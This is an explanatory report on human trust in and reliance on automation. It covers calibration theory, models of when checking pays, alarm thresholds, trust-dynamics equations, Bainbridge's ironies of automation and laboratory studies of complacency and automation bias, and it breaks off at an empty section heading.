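# Over-reliance and under-reliance on autonomous systems: trust, capability and the communication of intent

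## What trust, reliance and calibration mean

Trust in automation is a subject within human factors, the study of how people work with technical systems. Researchers examine when people let a machine act or decide for them, when they refuse its help, and how well either choice fits what the machine can do. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review whose definitions recent work on AI still uses, describes automation as technology that selects data, transforms information, makes decisions or controls processes. This definition covers autopilots as well as aids, which only advise or warn a person who then decides. It also covers autonomous systems, such as AI agents, which choose and carry out their own steps towards a goal with little moment-to-moment direction.

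Lee and See begin with failures of both over-reliance and under-reliance. On 10 June 1995 the cruise ship Royal Majesty, bound from Bermuda to Boston with 1,509 people aboard, ran onto a shoal off Nantucket Island, about 17 nautical miles from where its officers thought it was. Nobody was hurt, but damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, listed the watch officers' "overreliance" on the automated bridge first among the probable causes in *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997). It also blamed poor training, the design of the bridge system and one officer's failure to act on several cues. In a separate letter, the NTSB (1997) traced the position error to an antenna cable that came loose 52 minutes after the ship left port, more than 33 hours before the grounding.

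The opposite failure occurred in paper mills that the researcher Shoshana Zuboff studied for a 1988 book on computers at work. Lee and See report that some operators there rejected the automatic controllers, which undermined the controllers' potential contribution. *Computer transformations in the world of workers*, a review of the book in The Christian Science Monitor, describes how computerisation left some workers dependent on a machine they did not trust, while others learned to rely on it completely.

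### An attitude and a behaviour

Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent, whether a person or a machine, will help achieve one's goals under uncertainty and vulnerability. Reliance is the behaviour of letting the machine act or decide, or of following its advice. The distinction matters because workers can depend on a machine they distrust.

Earlier writers disagreed about what trust is. Some treated it as an expectation. In the most widely cited definition, from Mayer, Davis and Schoorman in 1995, trust is a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions. A few equated it with being in a risky position. Lee and See organised these definitions using a framework from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour. For example, an operator watches a controller hold a temperature steady for a week (belief),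 comes to feel that it will do the job (trust), decides to hand over the task (intention) and switches it on (reliance).

Distinguishing trust from reliance matters because workload, the effort of engaging the machine, the perceived risk and the operator's confidence in their own skill also affect the intention to rely. A shortage of time or a mistake in setting up the machine can then prevent the operator from acting on that intention. An operator may therefore trust a controller but still run the pump by hand because switching over would take too long, while an operator who doubts the controller may hand over anyway because six other jobs are waiting. Self-confidence had a measurable effect in one study of a car navigation aid that Lee and See review. The aid's errors reduced trust and reliance more among drivers in a familiar city, who were more confident of finding their own way, than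 among drivers in an unfamiliar one.

Trust and reliance can diverge. *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) reports that students choosing between human experts and AI trusted the experts more and relied on the AI more. They rated the experts higher as sources of knowledge, but social barriers made it harder to ask them. The evidence comes from interviews and think-aloud sessions, so it explains the students' choice better than it shows how common that choice is.

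Reliance is also rarely all or nothing. Lee and See treat it as a switch between engaging and disengaging the machine, but admit that this is a simplification, since a machine may have many modes and a person may hand over only some of the work. Some researchers use "compliance" for acting on a warning and "reliance" only for leaving things alone while the machine indicates that all is normal. The broader sense of reliance, which covers both, is more useful for comparing aids with autonomous systems.

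### Use, misuse, disuse and abuse

The older vocabulary for reliance that goes wrong comes from Parasuraman and Riley (1997), in *Humans and Automation*. They distinguish four things:

- Use is the voluntary switching on or off of automation by its operators.
- Misuse is over-reliance, which can end in poor monitoring or biased decisions.
- Disuse is the neglect or underuse of automation.
- Abuse is the work of designers and managers, who automate functions without due regard for what this does to human performance.

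False alarms are a common cause of disuse, and Parasuraman and Riley point out that designers often overlook how the rarity of real faults contributes to them. Suppose one check in every 1,000 involves a fault, and an alarm sounds wrongly in just 1% of the normal checks. Operators will then hear about ten false alarms for every real fault, from a device that its maker can truthfully describe as 99% accurate on normal readings. They will naturally tend to ignore it, and the designer is partly responsible. Abuse can also promote misuse, by leaving the operator with whatever duties the automation does not cover. The part of the NTSB's finding on the Royal Majesty that concerns training and design fits abuse at least as well as misuse.

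The term "misuse" misleadingly suggests wrongdoing. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, a paper on large language models, note that the behaviour is typically unintentional. They match misuse to over-reliance and disuse to under-reliance, and this report uses those plainer terms from here on. Over-reliance means accepting a machine's output or action when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting or not using the machine when it is right.

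These definitions let an experimenter count cases, but they miss complacency, which is monitoring a machine less than the likelihood and consequences of failure warrant. A navigator who never cross-checks a working satellite receiver is complacent, but this isn't counted as over-reliance as long as the receiver is right. The count stays at zero until the receiver fails, for example because a cable comes loose.

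### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Trust that does not match the machine's capability is one cause of both over-reliance and under-reliance. Calibration is the correspondence between trust and capability. Lee and See plot it on a graph, with the machine's capability on the horizontal axis, the person's trust on the vertical axis, and a diagonal line marking perfect calibration. Above the line is overtrust, which may lead to over-reliance, and below it is distrust, which may lead to under-reliance. Workload, time and other factors also affect reliance, so neither outcome is certain.

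Resolution is how finely a person's trust distinguishes higher from lower capability. Suppose three aids are right 60%, 75% and 90% of the time, and trust is measured as the success rate a person expects. Someone who expects 75% from all three is right about the average but has no resolution. Someone who expects 40%, 55% and 70% has the differences exactly right but underestimates every aid by 20 percentage points. Telling people that the aids are better than they think would correct the underestimates, but it would not help someone who cannot tell the aids apart.

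Trust also varies in functional specificity, which is high when people trust particular functions or modes and low when they trust the system as a whole. People can trust one part of a system separately from another. In process-control experiments that Lee and See cite, a fault in one automatic controller did not lower operators' trust in similar controllers that worked independently of it. Some institutions now have rules that reflect this idea. The New York court system's policy for its judges and staff deems general-purpose AI tools unsuitable for legal research and writing, and treats translation and transcription tools as less sensitive. Lawyers have a duty to check AI output in proportion to the tool and the task, which Williams (2026), in *From Process to Evidence*, interprets as a demand for functional specificity.

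Temporal specificity is the degree to which trust follows changes in capability from moment to moment, including changes caused by the surroundings. When fully working, the Royal Majesty's receiver could fix the ship's position to within 100 metres. It lost that accuracy when the cable came loose, but the officers went on plotting from it as before. The ship would still have run aground if their trust had perfectly matched the receiver's long-run record.

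Calibrating trust requires knowing how capable the machine is, and Williams argues that in law nobody knows this. Existing studies record how often particular tools failed at a single point in time, but not how serious the failures were or how easily a reader would catch them, so a lawyer required to understand a tool's limits has little to calibrate against. Trust can also match capability by luck, as when someone who trusts every machine equally happens to use one that deserves it. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) gives a stricter condition from the literature, under which trust is appropriate only when the machine's trustworthiness causes it.

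### Performance, process and purpose

Lee and See divide the information on which a person can base trust in a machine into three kinds, which they take from earlier experiments by Lee and Moray. Performance is what the machine does, including its record of reliability and how predictable it is. Process is how the machine works, and whether its methods suit the situation. Purpose is why its designers built it, and whether the present use is one they intended. For software that marks suspicious areas on medical scans, performance would be the share of tumours it has caught, and process would be the image features it uses. Its purpose might be to screen healthy adults, in which case a doctor who used it on patients recovering from surgery would be going beyond what the designers intended, however good its record.

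Operators seem to distinguish between these bases of trust. Lee and Moray asked people running a pasteurisation system to rate their trust on three scales, one for each basis. Changes in the system's performance mainly affected the performance ratings, while the presence or absence of a fault affected the process ratings most.

The three bases resemble the ability, integrity and benevolence that people look for in one another. The comparison with benevolence is the weakest, because a machine of the sort Lee and See had in mind has no goodwill towards anyone, and its purpose reflects only its designers' intentions. Trust in machines can also develop in a different order from trust between people, which often starts with observed reliability and ends in something like faith. Muir and Moray found that operators who had read a description of what the automation was for started with faith, and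 came to judge its dependability and predictability later. This makes sense, since a new user can read about the machine before seeing how it performs.

People also use one basis for trust to infer another. They infer how a system works from its results, and what results to expect from its stated purpose, and trust suffers when these conflict. Trust that rests on a single basis tends to be fragile because one surprise can remove all its support.

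What a machine communicates about itself can therefore improve trust or distort it. Showing past results by situation gives the operator evidence about performance, and showing the intermediate steps in a calculation gives evidence about process if the operator can follow them. Intent, meaning the goal an agent is pursuing and the steps it is about to take, matters more for an autonomous system than for the controllers of 2004, whose designers had set the goal in advance. An agent that picks its own steps may do something different on each run. Its stated goal is evidence about purpose, and its planned steps are evidence about process. An observer can then learn about performance by checking whether the agent takes those steps as announced.

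How much a person should trust a machine also depends on how well they have communicated what they want. Trust concerns whether the machine will help with the person's own goals, so a highly capable machine that has misunderstood the request deserves little trust for that job.

Displays can also raise trust without conveying anything about capability. Lee and See report that a formal photograph of the author made a research article seem more trustworthy, and that more realistic imagery increased both trust in a target-detection aid and reliance on its cues. They advise designers to aim for appropriate trust rather than greater trust. They also suggest that a simpler, less capable machine might sometimes be better than a complex one that its operators cannot understand, though they leave this as a question for research.

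### Why the rate of agreement is not enough

Whether reliance is appropriate depends on which outputs a person accepts, and an average acceptance rate can hide this completely. Suppose an aid gives 100 recommendations, of which 80 are right and 20 wrong. One person accepts 80 at random, which on average means 64 right ones and 16 wrong ones. Another accepts exactly the 80 right ones. A third accepts all 100.

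| Person | Right, accepted | Right, rejected | Wrong, accepted | Wrong, rejected | Over-reliance (share of wrong ones accepted) | Under-reliance (share of right ones rejected) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts 80 at random | 64 | 16 | 16 | 4 | 80% | 20% |
| Accepts the 80 right ones | 80 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 0% | 0% |
| Accepts all 100 | 80 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 100% | 0% |

The random accepter and the perfect judge both agree with the aid 80% of the time. The random accepter even looks well calibrated, because an 80% acceptance rate matches the aid's 80% accuracy, but cannot tell a good recommendation from a bad one. If the questions are yes-or-no, so that rejecting a wrong answer yields the right one, the random accepter gets 68 of 100 questions right, the perfect judge gets all 100, and someone who accepts every recommendation gets 80. Rejecting recommendations at random is therefore worse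 than accepting them all, even though it lowers the rate of over-reliance.

Raees and Papangelis make the same complaint about research practice in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026). They reviewed 22 experiments on people making decisions with AI advice, excluding studies that reported only accuracy, agreement or how often people changed their answers. Even among these 22, 13 measured over-reliance and only 8 measured under-reliance. In 20 of them, participants answered before seeing the advice, which lets the experimenter distinguish people who followed the machine from people who already agreed with it.

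*AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of teams answering questions with AI help, reports the two errors separately. Teams missed 3.9% of their opportunities to benefit from correct advice, and wrong advice misled them in 1.7% of the cases where their first answer was correct. These rates take the team's first answer into account, so they are not directly comparable with the percentages in the table. Researchers still disagree about which measure is best and whether calibrated trust is the right goal.

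The evidence on how these mismatches arise and how communication affects them starts with theory and laboratory experiments, where the researcher knows which outputs were wrong. Randomised trials with professionals and records of deployed systems are closer to ordinary work. Accident investigations reconstruct single failures in detail, and questionnaires measure people's trust, which may not match what they do.

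## Theory: when relying on a machine pays, and how trust changes

Some theories of reliance prescribe what a person should do, based on how often a machine errs and the consequences of its errors. Others predict how trust and use change with experience. These theories give experimenters a standard for what counts as too much or too little reliance, and predictions to test, though none of them by itself shows how people behave.

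### When a check is worth its cost

Consider an aid that is right with probability *a*. An undetected error costs *L*. A check costs *c* and catches an error with probability *d*. Someone who accepts every output unchecked loses (1 − *a*) × *L* per case on average. Someone who always checks pays *c* each time and still loses (1 − *a*) × (1 − *d*) × *L* through errors that the check misses. Subtracting the second loss from the first gives the average saving, so a check pays when

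(1 − *a*) × *d* × *L* > *c*

Suppose a check costs $5 and catches 80% of errors, and an undetected error costs $1,000. Checking an aid that is right 99% of the time saves $8 on average, so the check is worthwhile. If the aid is right 99.5% of the time, checking saves only $4, less than the check costs. The break-even accuracy is 99.375%.

Few users could tell from experience which side of the break-even point they were on. After 100 checks, about 45% of people using the 99% aid would have caught no errors, as would about 67% of those using the 99.5% aid. The wrong choice loses little this close to the break-even point. Skipping the check on the 99% aid loses 3 per case on average, and checking the 99.5% aid loses 1.

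Accuracy usually varies from case to case, and this variation matters more. If one case in ten is hard, an aid that is right 99.5% of the time overall might be right in 99.9% of easy cases and 95.9% of hard ones. A check then saves 0.8 on an easy case and almost 33 on a hard one. The best policy is to check only the hard cases, which requires trust with enough resolution for the person to tell hard cases from easy ones.

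The rule assumes that checking does no harm. If the checker also overturns one correct answer in 200, and each such mistake costs 1,000, the harm cancels about 5 of the 8 that checking the 99% aid saves, so checking it is no longer worthwhile.

A similar comparison shows when an aid is worth using at all. Suppose each error causes a loss of 1,000, and a person working alone is right 98% of the time but their effort adds a loss of 20 per case. Their average loss is 40 per case, compared with 30 for accepting the output of an aid that is right 97% of the time. People who refuse every aid less accurate than themselves will therefore reject some that would reduce their losses.

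Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki used similar reasoning in 2000 to object to how researchers diagnosed complacency. They argued that monitoring a reliable machine less often is complacency only if the person monitors less than some stated optimum, and that a missed failure does not prove they did. Someone who rightly stops checking the aid that is correct 99.5% of the time will let through about five errors in every 1,000 cases. They will also score 100% for over-reliance because they accept every wrong output, even though they are following the policy with the lowest expected loss.

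The objection leaves open who weighs the effort of checking against the loss from an error. Each check takes the operator's time and attention, but passengers or patients may bear most of the loss. If the true loss is 2,000 and the operator acts as though it were 1,000, they will leave the 99.5% aid unchecked when a check would save 8. That choice is optimal under the operator's figure but complacent given the true loss. Checking also takes more effort when there is competing work, which fits the finding in the review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) that complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention.

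Different models also give different best strategies. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* calculates how often operators should look at each task in a flight simulation with one automated task. Unlike in the simple rule above, where reliability is central, the best strategy in this model is the same however reliable the automation is. Judging an operator complacent is therefore justified only if the model used to define the best strategy is sound.

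A rival explanation is that operators learn to monitor less, without calculating costs. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* describes a computer simulation of an operator, built from simple linked units. The simulation reproduces the basic decline in monitoring and the effect of handing control back to the operator from time to time. The checking rule has no term for recent practice, so if such handovers improve monitoring while reliability and costs stay the same, the rule alone cannot explain why.

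### Alarms, and what silence means

An alarm tells people when to check, so its value depends on how often it is right when it sounds and when it stays silent. Signal detection theory, the mathematics of telling events from noise, separates these. Let *h* be the share of real events that set off the alarm, *f* the share of normal readings that set it off wrongly, and *p* the share of readings with a real event. Bayes' theorem then gives

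share of alarms that are true = *hp* / (*hp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

Consider a device that detects 95% of events and gives false alarms in 5% of normal cases, when 1% of readings contain an event. In 10,000 readings, it sounds for 95 of the 100 events and 495 of the 9,900 normal cases, so only 95 of its 590 alarms, or about 16%, are true. This is again because events are rare. If half of all readings contained an event, 95% of the same device's alarms would be true.

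An alarm that is usually false may still be worth answering. Answering all 590 alarms means 495 wasted responses for 95 useful ones, which is worthwhile as long as leaving an event unanswered is more than about 5.2 times as bad as a wasted response. This is plainly true for a smoke detector. Silence from this device is also highly informative, since only 5 of the 9,410 silent readings miss an event.

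Meyer (2004), in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, called the two responses compliance and, in the narrower sense of the word, reliance. An earlier experiment, in *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (2001), had suggested that they might differ. One of Meyer's examples is a cockpit warning of ice in the carburettor, which can stop an engine. A pilot who treats the ice when the warning light comes on is complying, and one who takes no precautions while the light is off is relying on the warning system.

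In Meyer's analysis, compliance with alarms should depend only on the share of alarms that are true, and reliance on silence only on the share of silent readings that are normal. False alarms should therefore weaken only compliance, and misses only reliance on silence. However, Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler (2012) found in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance* that a lower share of true alarms also weakened reliance on silence.

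A designer can't improve both responses just by moving the alarm's threshold, the sensor reading at which it sounds. The table shows three thresholds for the same sensor over 10,000 readings with 100 events, assuming that the noise follows a bell curve of the same width with and without an event.

| Threshold | Events caught | Events missed | False alarms | Alarms that are true | Silent readings that hide an event |
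|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 98 | 2 | 990 | 9% | 1 in 4,000 |
| Middle | 95 | 5 | 495 | 16% | 1 in 1,900 |
| High | 83 | 17 | 99 | 46% | 1 in 590 |

Lowering the alarm threshold makes it safer to rely on the alarm's silence, but it also makes each alarm less worth acting on. Raising the threshold does the reverse, and only a better sensor improves both.

If a missed event is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the total harm equals that of about 1,200 false alarms at the low setting, 1,000 at the middle and 1,800 at the high, so the middle setting is best. If a missed event is 1,000 times as bad, the low setting is best, which is why designers of safety-critical alarms usually prefer low thresholds. These sums assume that somebody responds to every alarm. If operators tire of the middle device and ignore half its alarms, more than 50 of the 100 events will go unanswered, compared with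 17 for the high-threshold device if they always obey it. The less sensitive alarm may therefore protect them better, depending on how people react to false alarms, which can't be derived from the mathematics.

### Lee and Moray's equations

Signal detection theory describes a person facing a device with known error rates. Real operators have to form an opinion of the machine as they go along. In 1992 John Lee and Neville Moray published an equation for this process, which they fitted to trust ratings from their pasteurisation experiment. Raeth and Reising (1998), in *Building the LEM2∗R3 Model of Pilot Trust and Dynamic Workload Allocation*, give it with its coefficients, which multiply out to:

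trust now = 0.570 × previous trust + 0.062 × performance now − 0.013 × previous performance − 0.740 × fault now + 0.296 × previous fault

Trust runs from 1 to 10 and performance from 0 to 100. The fault term is zero when nothing is wrong. Otherwise it is 1, 2, 3 or 4, for gaps of 15%, 20%, 30% or 35% between the setting the operator chose and what the system delivered. The previous fault has a plus sign because it already lowered previous trust, and adding it back cancels part of the loss carried forward. Lee and Moray went back only one trial because adding earlier trials did not improve the fit.

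At a steady performance of 80 with no faults, trust settles at about 9.1. The table shows what happens if a 30% fault then occurs for one trial and cuts performance to 60. The last two columns are for two operators who choose automatic control whenever their trust exceeds their confidence in their own manual control.

| Trial | Fault code | Performance | Trust | Self-confidence of 7.0 | Self-confidence of 8.5 |
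|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the fault | 0 | 80 | 9.1 | Automatic | Automatic |
| 1 | 3 | 60 | 5.7 | Manual | Manual |
| 2 | 0 | 80 | 8.3 | Automatic | Manual |
| 3 | 0 | 80 | 8.6 | Automatic | Automatic |
| 4 | 0 | 80 | 8.8 | Automatic | Automatic |

Trust drops at once, regains most of the loss on the next trial and then recovers slowly. If the fault and the poor performance persist, trust keeps falling, to 4.8 and 4.4 on the next two trials and eventually to about 3.7. The two operators trust the machine equally throughout, but the more self-confident one keeps it switched off for longer.

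The choice in the table is a simplified version of a second equation, which Lee and Moray published in 1994:

use now = *φ* × previous use + *A* × (trust − self-confidence) + *B* × personal bias + random variation

Use is the share of control that the operator gives to the machine, and *φ*, *A* and *B* are weights. The first term represents habit, and the bias is the operator's general inclination towards automatic or manual control. In Lee's thesis, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (1992), a model of this kind accounted for 60.9% to 86.5% of the variance in the use of three automatic controllers.

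The trust equation fits its data well, but those data came from only one plant. Rodriguez Rodriguez, Bustamante Orellana and colleagues (2023), in *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation*, object that the equation does not explain why past trust, performance and faults should simply add up, and that it may not apply beyond the original experiment. It can also give impossible values at the extremes, such as a trust score of 11.4 on a scale that ends at 10 when performance is steady at 100 with no faults.

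To adapt the equation to a fighter cockpit, Raeth and Reising added danger as a factor, a longer memory and a fault code for total failure. They concede that no experimental data support the extra fault code. They also ran the equation in 12-second steps, although Lee had derived it from six-minute intervals. Their forecasts of how novice and veteran pilots would react are therefore conjectures.

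A later model by Gao and Lee, which Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues describe, concentrates on the inertia in people's choices. The preference for automatic over manual control moves only part of the way towards each new piece of evidence:

preference now = (1 − *s*) × previous preference + *s* × new evidence + random variation

Suppose *s* is 0.2 and preference is +1, firmly in favour of automatic control, when the evidence turns to −1. Without the random part, preference goes to 0.6, 0.28, 0.02 and then −0.18. The operator keeps using automatic control for three steps after the evidence has turned against it and switches on the fourth. The same inertia would delay their return after a repair, so one mechanism predicts both over-reliance and under-reliance.

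### Trust as a running count

In Lee and Moray's equation old experience fades quickly, and after five trials only about 6% of the initial level of trust carries through. Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, assume instead that people accumulate evidence. Their model represents trust, from 0 to 1, as a Beta distribution, a probability curve whose shape depends on two running totals. One total, *α*, grows by an amount *w*ˢ after each success, and the other, *β*, grows by *w*ᶠ after each failure. The model's prediction is the mean of the curve:

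predicted trust = *α* / (*α* + *β*)

A person who starts with *α* = 6 and *β* = 2, and for whom a failure counts twice as much as a success (*w*ˢ = 1, *w*ᶠ = 2), has an initial trust of 0.75. Two successes raise it to 0.78 and then 0.80, a failure cuts it to 0.67, and two more successes bring it back only to 0.69 and then 0.71. If the failure had come after 20 successes instead of two, trust would have fallen from 0.93 to 0.87, less than half as far. The model predicts that early failures reduce trust more than late ones, and that trust becomes more stable with experience.

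It does not necessarily settle at the right level. For a machine that succeeds with probability *r*, trust tends towards

*r* × *w*ˢ / (*r* × *w*ˢ + (1 − *r*) × *w*ᶠ)

If successes and failures count equally, trust settles at *r* and is calibrated. If failures count double, trust settles at 0.82 for a machine that works 90% of the time and at 0.54 for one that works 70% of the time. If we read these values as expected success rates, the person underestimates both machines, however long they use them, and overestimates the difference between them.

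Guo and Yang tested the model on data from 39 people who steered four simulated drones while looking for threats in the drones' images. The drones' threat detector was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, and participants rated their trust after each of 100 trials. Given the first ten ratings and every tenth one after that, the model predicted the rest with a typical error of 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.101 for a version of Lee and Moray's equation that used only the drones' performance record. The detector's failures generally affected trust more than its successes did.

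The averages conceal differences between participants. Guo and Yang sorted them into "Bayesian decision makers", whose trust moved roughly as the model predicts, "oscillators", whose trust swung widely, and "disbelievers", whose trust stayed low throughout. Four participants reported almost no trust nearly all the time, and a model of learning from experience explains little about people who do not appear to learn from it.

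A more serious weakness is that the running count assumes a machine's ability never changes. After 100 straight successes, the person in the example would have a trust of 0.98, and ten failures in a row would lower it only to 0.83. In Lee and Moray's equation, trust would fall steeply within a trial or two. The running count is therefore suited to a machine whose reliability is unknown but stable. Lee and Moray's equation gives older trials less weight, so it is a better fit for a machine that can break, as the Royal Majesty's receiver did.

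Guo and Yang also assume that people learn at once whether the machine succeeded. But someone who notices only half the failures of a machine that works 90% of the time sees an apparent success rate of 95%, and with failures counting double, their trust settles at 0.90 rather than 0.82. Higher trust may lead them to check less and so notice even fewer failures. Conversely, someone who switches the machine off after a bad start sees no successes that could restore their trust. Both over-reliance and under-reliance could therefore sustain themselves.

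Later work changes where the evidence comes from or how people store it. *TIP* (2023) extends the running count to second-hand experience, so a person's trust in a robot also depends on the trust a teammate reports. Lebiere, Blaha and colleagues (2021), in *Adaptive Cognitive Mechanisms to Maintain Calibrated Trust and Reliance in Automation*, simulate a person who decides by recalling past instances. The simulation reproduced people's decisions to rely on an automated assistant in a visual search, and its internal estimate of the assistant's reliability matched people's own ratings. Since models with different mechanisms can all fit trust ratings well, a good fit is weak evidence that people think the way the model describes. A good fit may still be enough for engineering. *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2018), for example, builds a model of human trust into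 a robot's planning.

### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

All these models treat a person's skill as fixed while the machine runs. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge had already argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that automation changes the person too. The paper, on industrial process control, describes designers who regard operators as unreliable and try to remove them from the system, but still leave them "the tasks which the designer cannot think how to automate". These usually include watching the machine and taking over when it fails, which are among the hardest parts of the job.

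Automation also erodes the skills and knowledge people need for these tasks. Manual skills fade without use, so a formerly expert operator who has spent years monitoring may overcorrect and make the process oscillate around its target. Something has usually gone wrong by the time operators take over, so they need more skill than average despite being out of practice. Knowledge of how the plant behaves fades too, and Bainbridge doubted that classroom teaching could replace it. The automated plants of 1983 depended on staff who had once run them by hand, experience that later operators would not have.

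Even a skilled operator needs time to work out the current state of the process. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. Someone who must take over from an automatic system within seconds has to act on minimal information.

People cannot reliably supervise automation just by watching more carefully. Bainbridge cited vigilance studies in which even highly motivated people could not maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when little happened. Making operators write down readings doesn't solve this, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. Automatic control can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it until the fault is beyond control. And when a computer decides faster than a person can, using more factors, nobody can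 check each decision in real time. Operators can judge only whether the results look acceptable, which Bainbridge called "an impossible task" when the computer was installed because human judgement was inadequate.

The argument also applies to under-reliance. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present on the night shift, or the operators switched the process to manual. Monitoring is dull but carries heavy responsibility, and it gives operators no chance to keep up the skills that the responsibility requires. They may therefore take back control for reasons unrelated to the machine's accuracy, such as practice or pride in their work.

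Bainbridge's theory predicts that takeovers will go worse the longer a machine has run without trouble. It gives no rate at which skill or awareness declines, so it can't be used to predict when a given operator will become unsafe. But it does reveal a gap in the checking rule, which treats the chance of catching an error as fixed. Suppose lack of practice halves that chance, from 80% to 40%. Checking the 99% aid then reduces the average loss per case by 4 instead of 8, which is less than the 5 that checking adds. Under the rule, the operator should stop checking, and would then lose the remaining practice. The average loss per case would rise from 7 to 10 even though the aid had not changed.

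Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or training them on simulators where that was impractical. Neither removes the difficulty entirely, because nobody can simulate an unforeseen fault. Operators who meet one must improvise, and Bainbridge found it ironic to train people to follow instructions and then put them in the system to provide intelligence. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) extends this point to the whole discipline, arguing that its usual remedies, including training and procedures, work only because of the human variability they are supposed to control. Bainbridge also argued that the most successful automated systems, which seldom need anyone to step in, may require the most spending on training.

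## Laboratory experiments on over-reliance

Bainbridge's claim that people are bad at monitoring a machine that seldom fails was based on industrial experience and on studies of people keeping watch. A decade later, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) tested a version of it in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*. They described their results as the first empirical evidence of how complacency affects performance.

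Their participants ran a simplified flight simulation with three tasks: keeping a target centred with a joystick, managing fuel and watching engine gauges for faults. An automatic system dealt with most of the gauge faults, and participants had to catch the ones it missed. For some participants, the system's reliability stayed at either 87.5% or 56.25%. For the others, it switched between those two levels every ten minutes. Participants caught 33% of the system's failures on average when its reliability was constant, compared with 82% when it varied. The difference emerged after about 20 minutes.

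The system's reliability averaged about 72% in both conditions, so its overall record cannot explain the difference. Behaving the same way throughout seems to have led people to stop watching the system, even though it missed many faults.

In another experiment, monitoring was the only task. Participants detected failures very efficiently, regardless of the system's reliability. They could therefore see the faults, and the problem arose only when other work competed for their attention. This is consistent with the vigilance studies that Bainbridge cited, in which very little happened for long periods, because here faults occurred every few minutes.

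Moray and Inagaki's objection to diagnoses of complacency applies to this experiment, which counted the failures people detected, not how often they looked at the gauges. Someone could have looked as often as was sensible and still missed a failure. But this doesn't explain why people with the variable system, who had the same tasks, caught more than twice as many failures.

### Omission and commission

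People show automation bias when they use an automated aid's output in place of their own search and checking. This can lead to errors of omission, in which they fail to respond to a problem because the aid did not alert them to it, and errors of commission, in which they follow a wrong instruction from the aid without checking it or despite evidence against it.

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people who had an aid with people who did not. Skitka's report for NASA, *Automation*, describes the experiment in detail. Eighty undergraduates flew eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes each. They had to keep a target centred, press a button whenever they passed a waypoint on a map, and press other buttons when gauges entered a red zone. For half of them, an aid announced these events and told them what to do.

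Of the 100 events, the aid handled 88 correctly, failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on six, for example by reporting that a gauge was in the red when it was not. Participants knew that the aid could make mistakes and that the gauges and map were always accurate. They could therefore have caught every error by looking at another part of the same screen. The table shows the average number of correct responses.

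| Events | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 that the aid handled correctly | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 6 that the aid failed to announce | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| 6 on which the aid gave a wrong instruction | 2.1 | 6.0 |
| All 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

People with the aid missed 41% of the events it failed to announce, while people without it missed 3% of the same events. Those with the aid also followed 65% of the wrong instructions. Almost a quarter of them followed all six, and only one person followed none. The total implies the 6.0 in the last column, because people without an aid are counted as correct for not following instructions they never received.

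Even on that generous scoring, the aid improved overall performance by five events in 100. The abstract of the 1999 paper states that participants without automation outperformed those with it, which is true of the 12 events on which the aid failed but not of all 100. Participants with the aid averaged 88.7 correct responses, only 0.7 more than they would have got by always following it. They corrected between five and six of its errors, but failed to respond properly to about five of the events it had handled correctly.

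Participants over-relied on the aid even though they underestimated its accuracy. On average, they estimated that 82% of its instructions were correct, when the true figure was 94%, so too high an opinion of the aid doesn't explain their errors. Participants who said that the aid let them offload responsibility made more errors of commission, with a correlation of 0.66, but they answered this question after the flights, so some may have been explaining their behaviour to themselves.

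By the checking rule, it makes sense to skip a check when an error has no consequences for the checker, and these students were taking part for course credit. They might have looked at the gauges more often if a mistake had mattered to them, although checking took only a glance.

### Looking without seeing

In their 2010 review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey explain complacency and automation bias as overlapping results of how people divide their attention. People with several tasks cannot watch everything, so they have a reason to look away from an aid that usually works, and every uneventful period makes this seem like the right decision. They then take in less of the evidence that would reveal a failure. This leads to errors of omission when the aid fails to give a needed warning and errors of commission when it gives bad advice.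 After noticing a failure, people pay more attention to the aid for a while.

This account fits the 1993 results well. People have repeated reasons to check a system whose reliability keeps changing, and people whose only task is monitoring do not need to divide their attention.

People can also look straight at the right display and miss the fault, because looking at something does not guarantee processing it. A similar effect is inattentional blindness, in which people concentrating on one thing can fail to notice something else in plain view. For example, if an aid wrongly announces that the left-hand gauge is in the red, a busy operator may glance at the gauge to check, expecting to see red, and press the button without noticing that the needle is in the normal range.

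Later experiments with a process-control aid distinguished three ways people come to follow wrong advice. Some check only part of the relevant information. Some see information that contradicts the aid and discount it. Others look at the contradictory information without taking it in. Requiring operators to open every relevant reading would help only with incomplete checking, because they could still discount a contradictory reading or see only what they expected.

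The attention account is hard to refute if researchers record only errors, because any miss could come from not looking or from looking without taking in the information. To test it, researchers need to record what people looked at and preferably also what they remember. Skitka's experiment recorded button presses, so it shows how often students followed wrong instructions but not which explanation applied.

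### A robot in a staged fire

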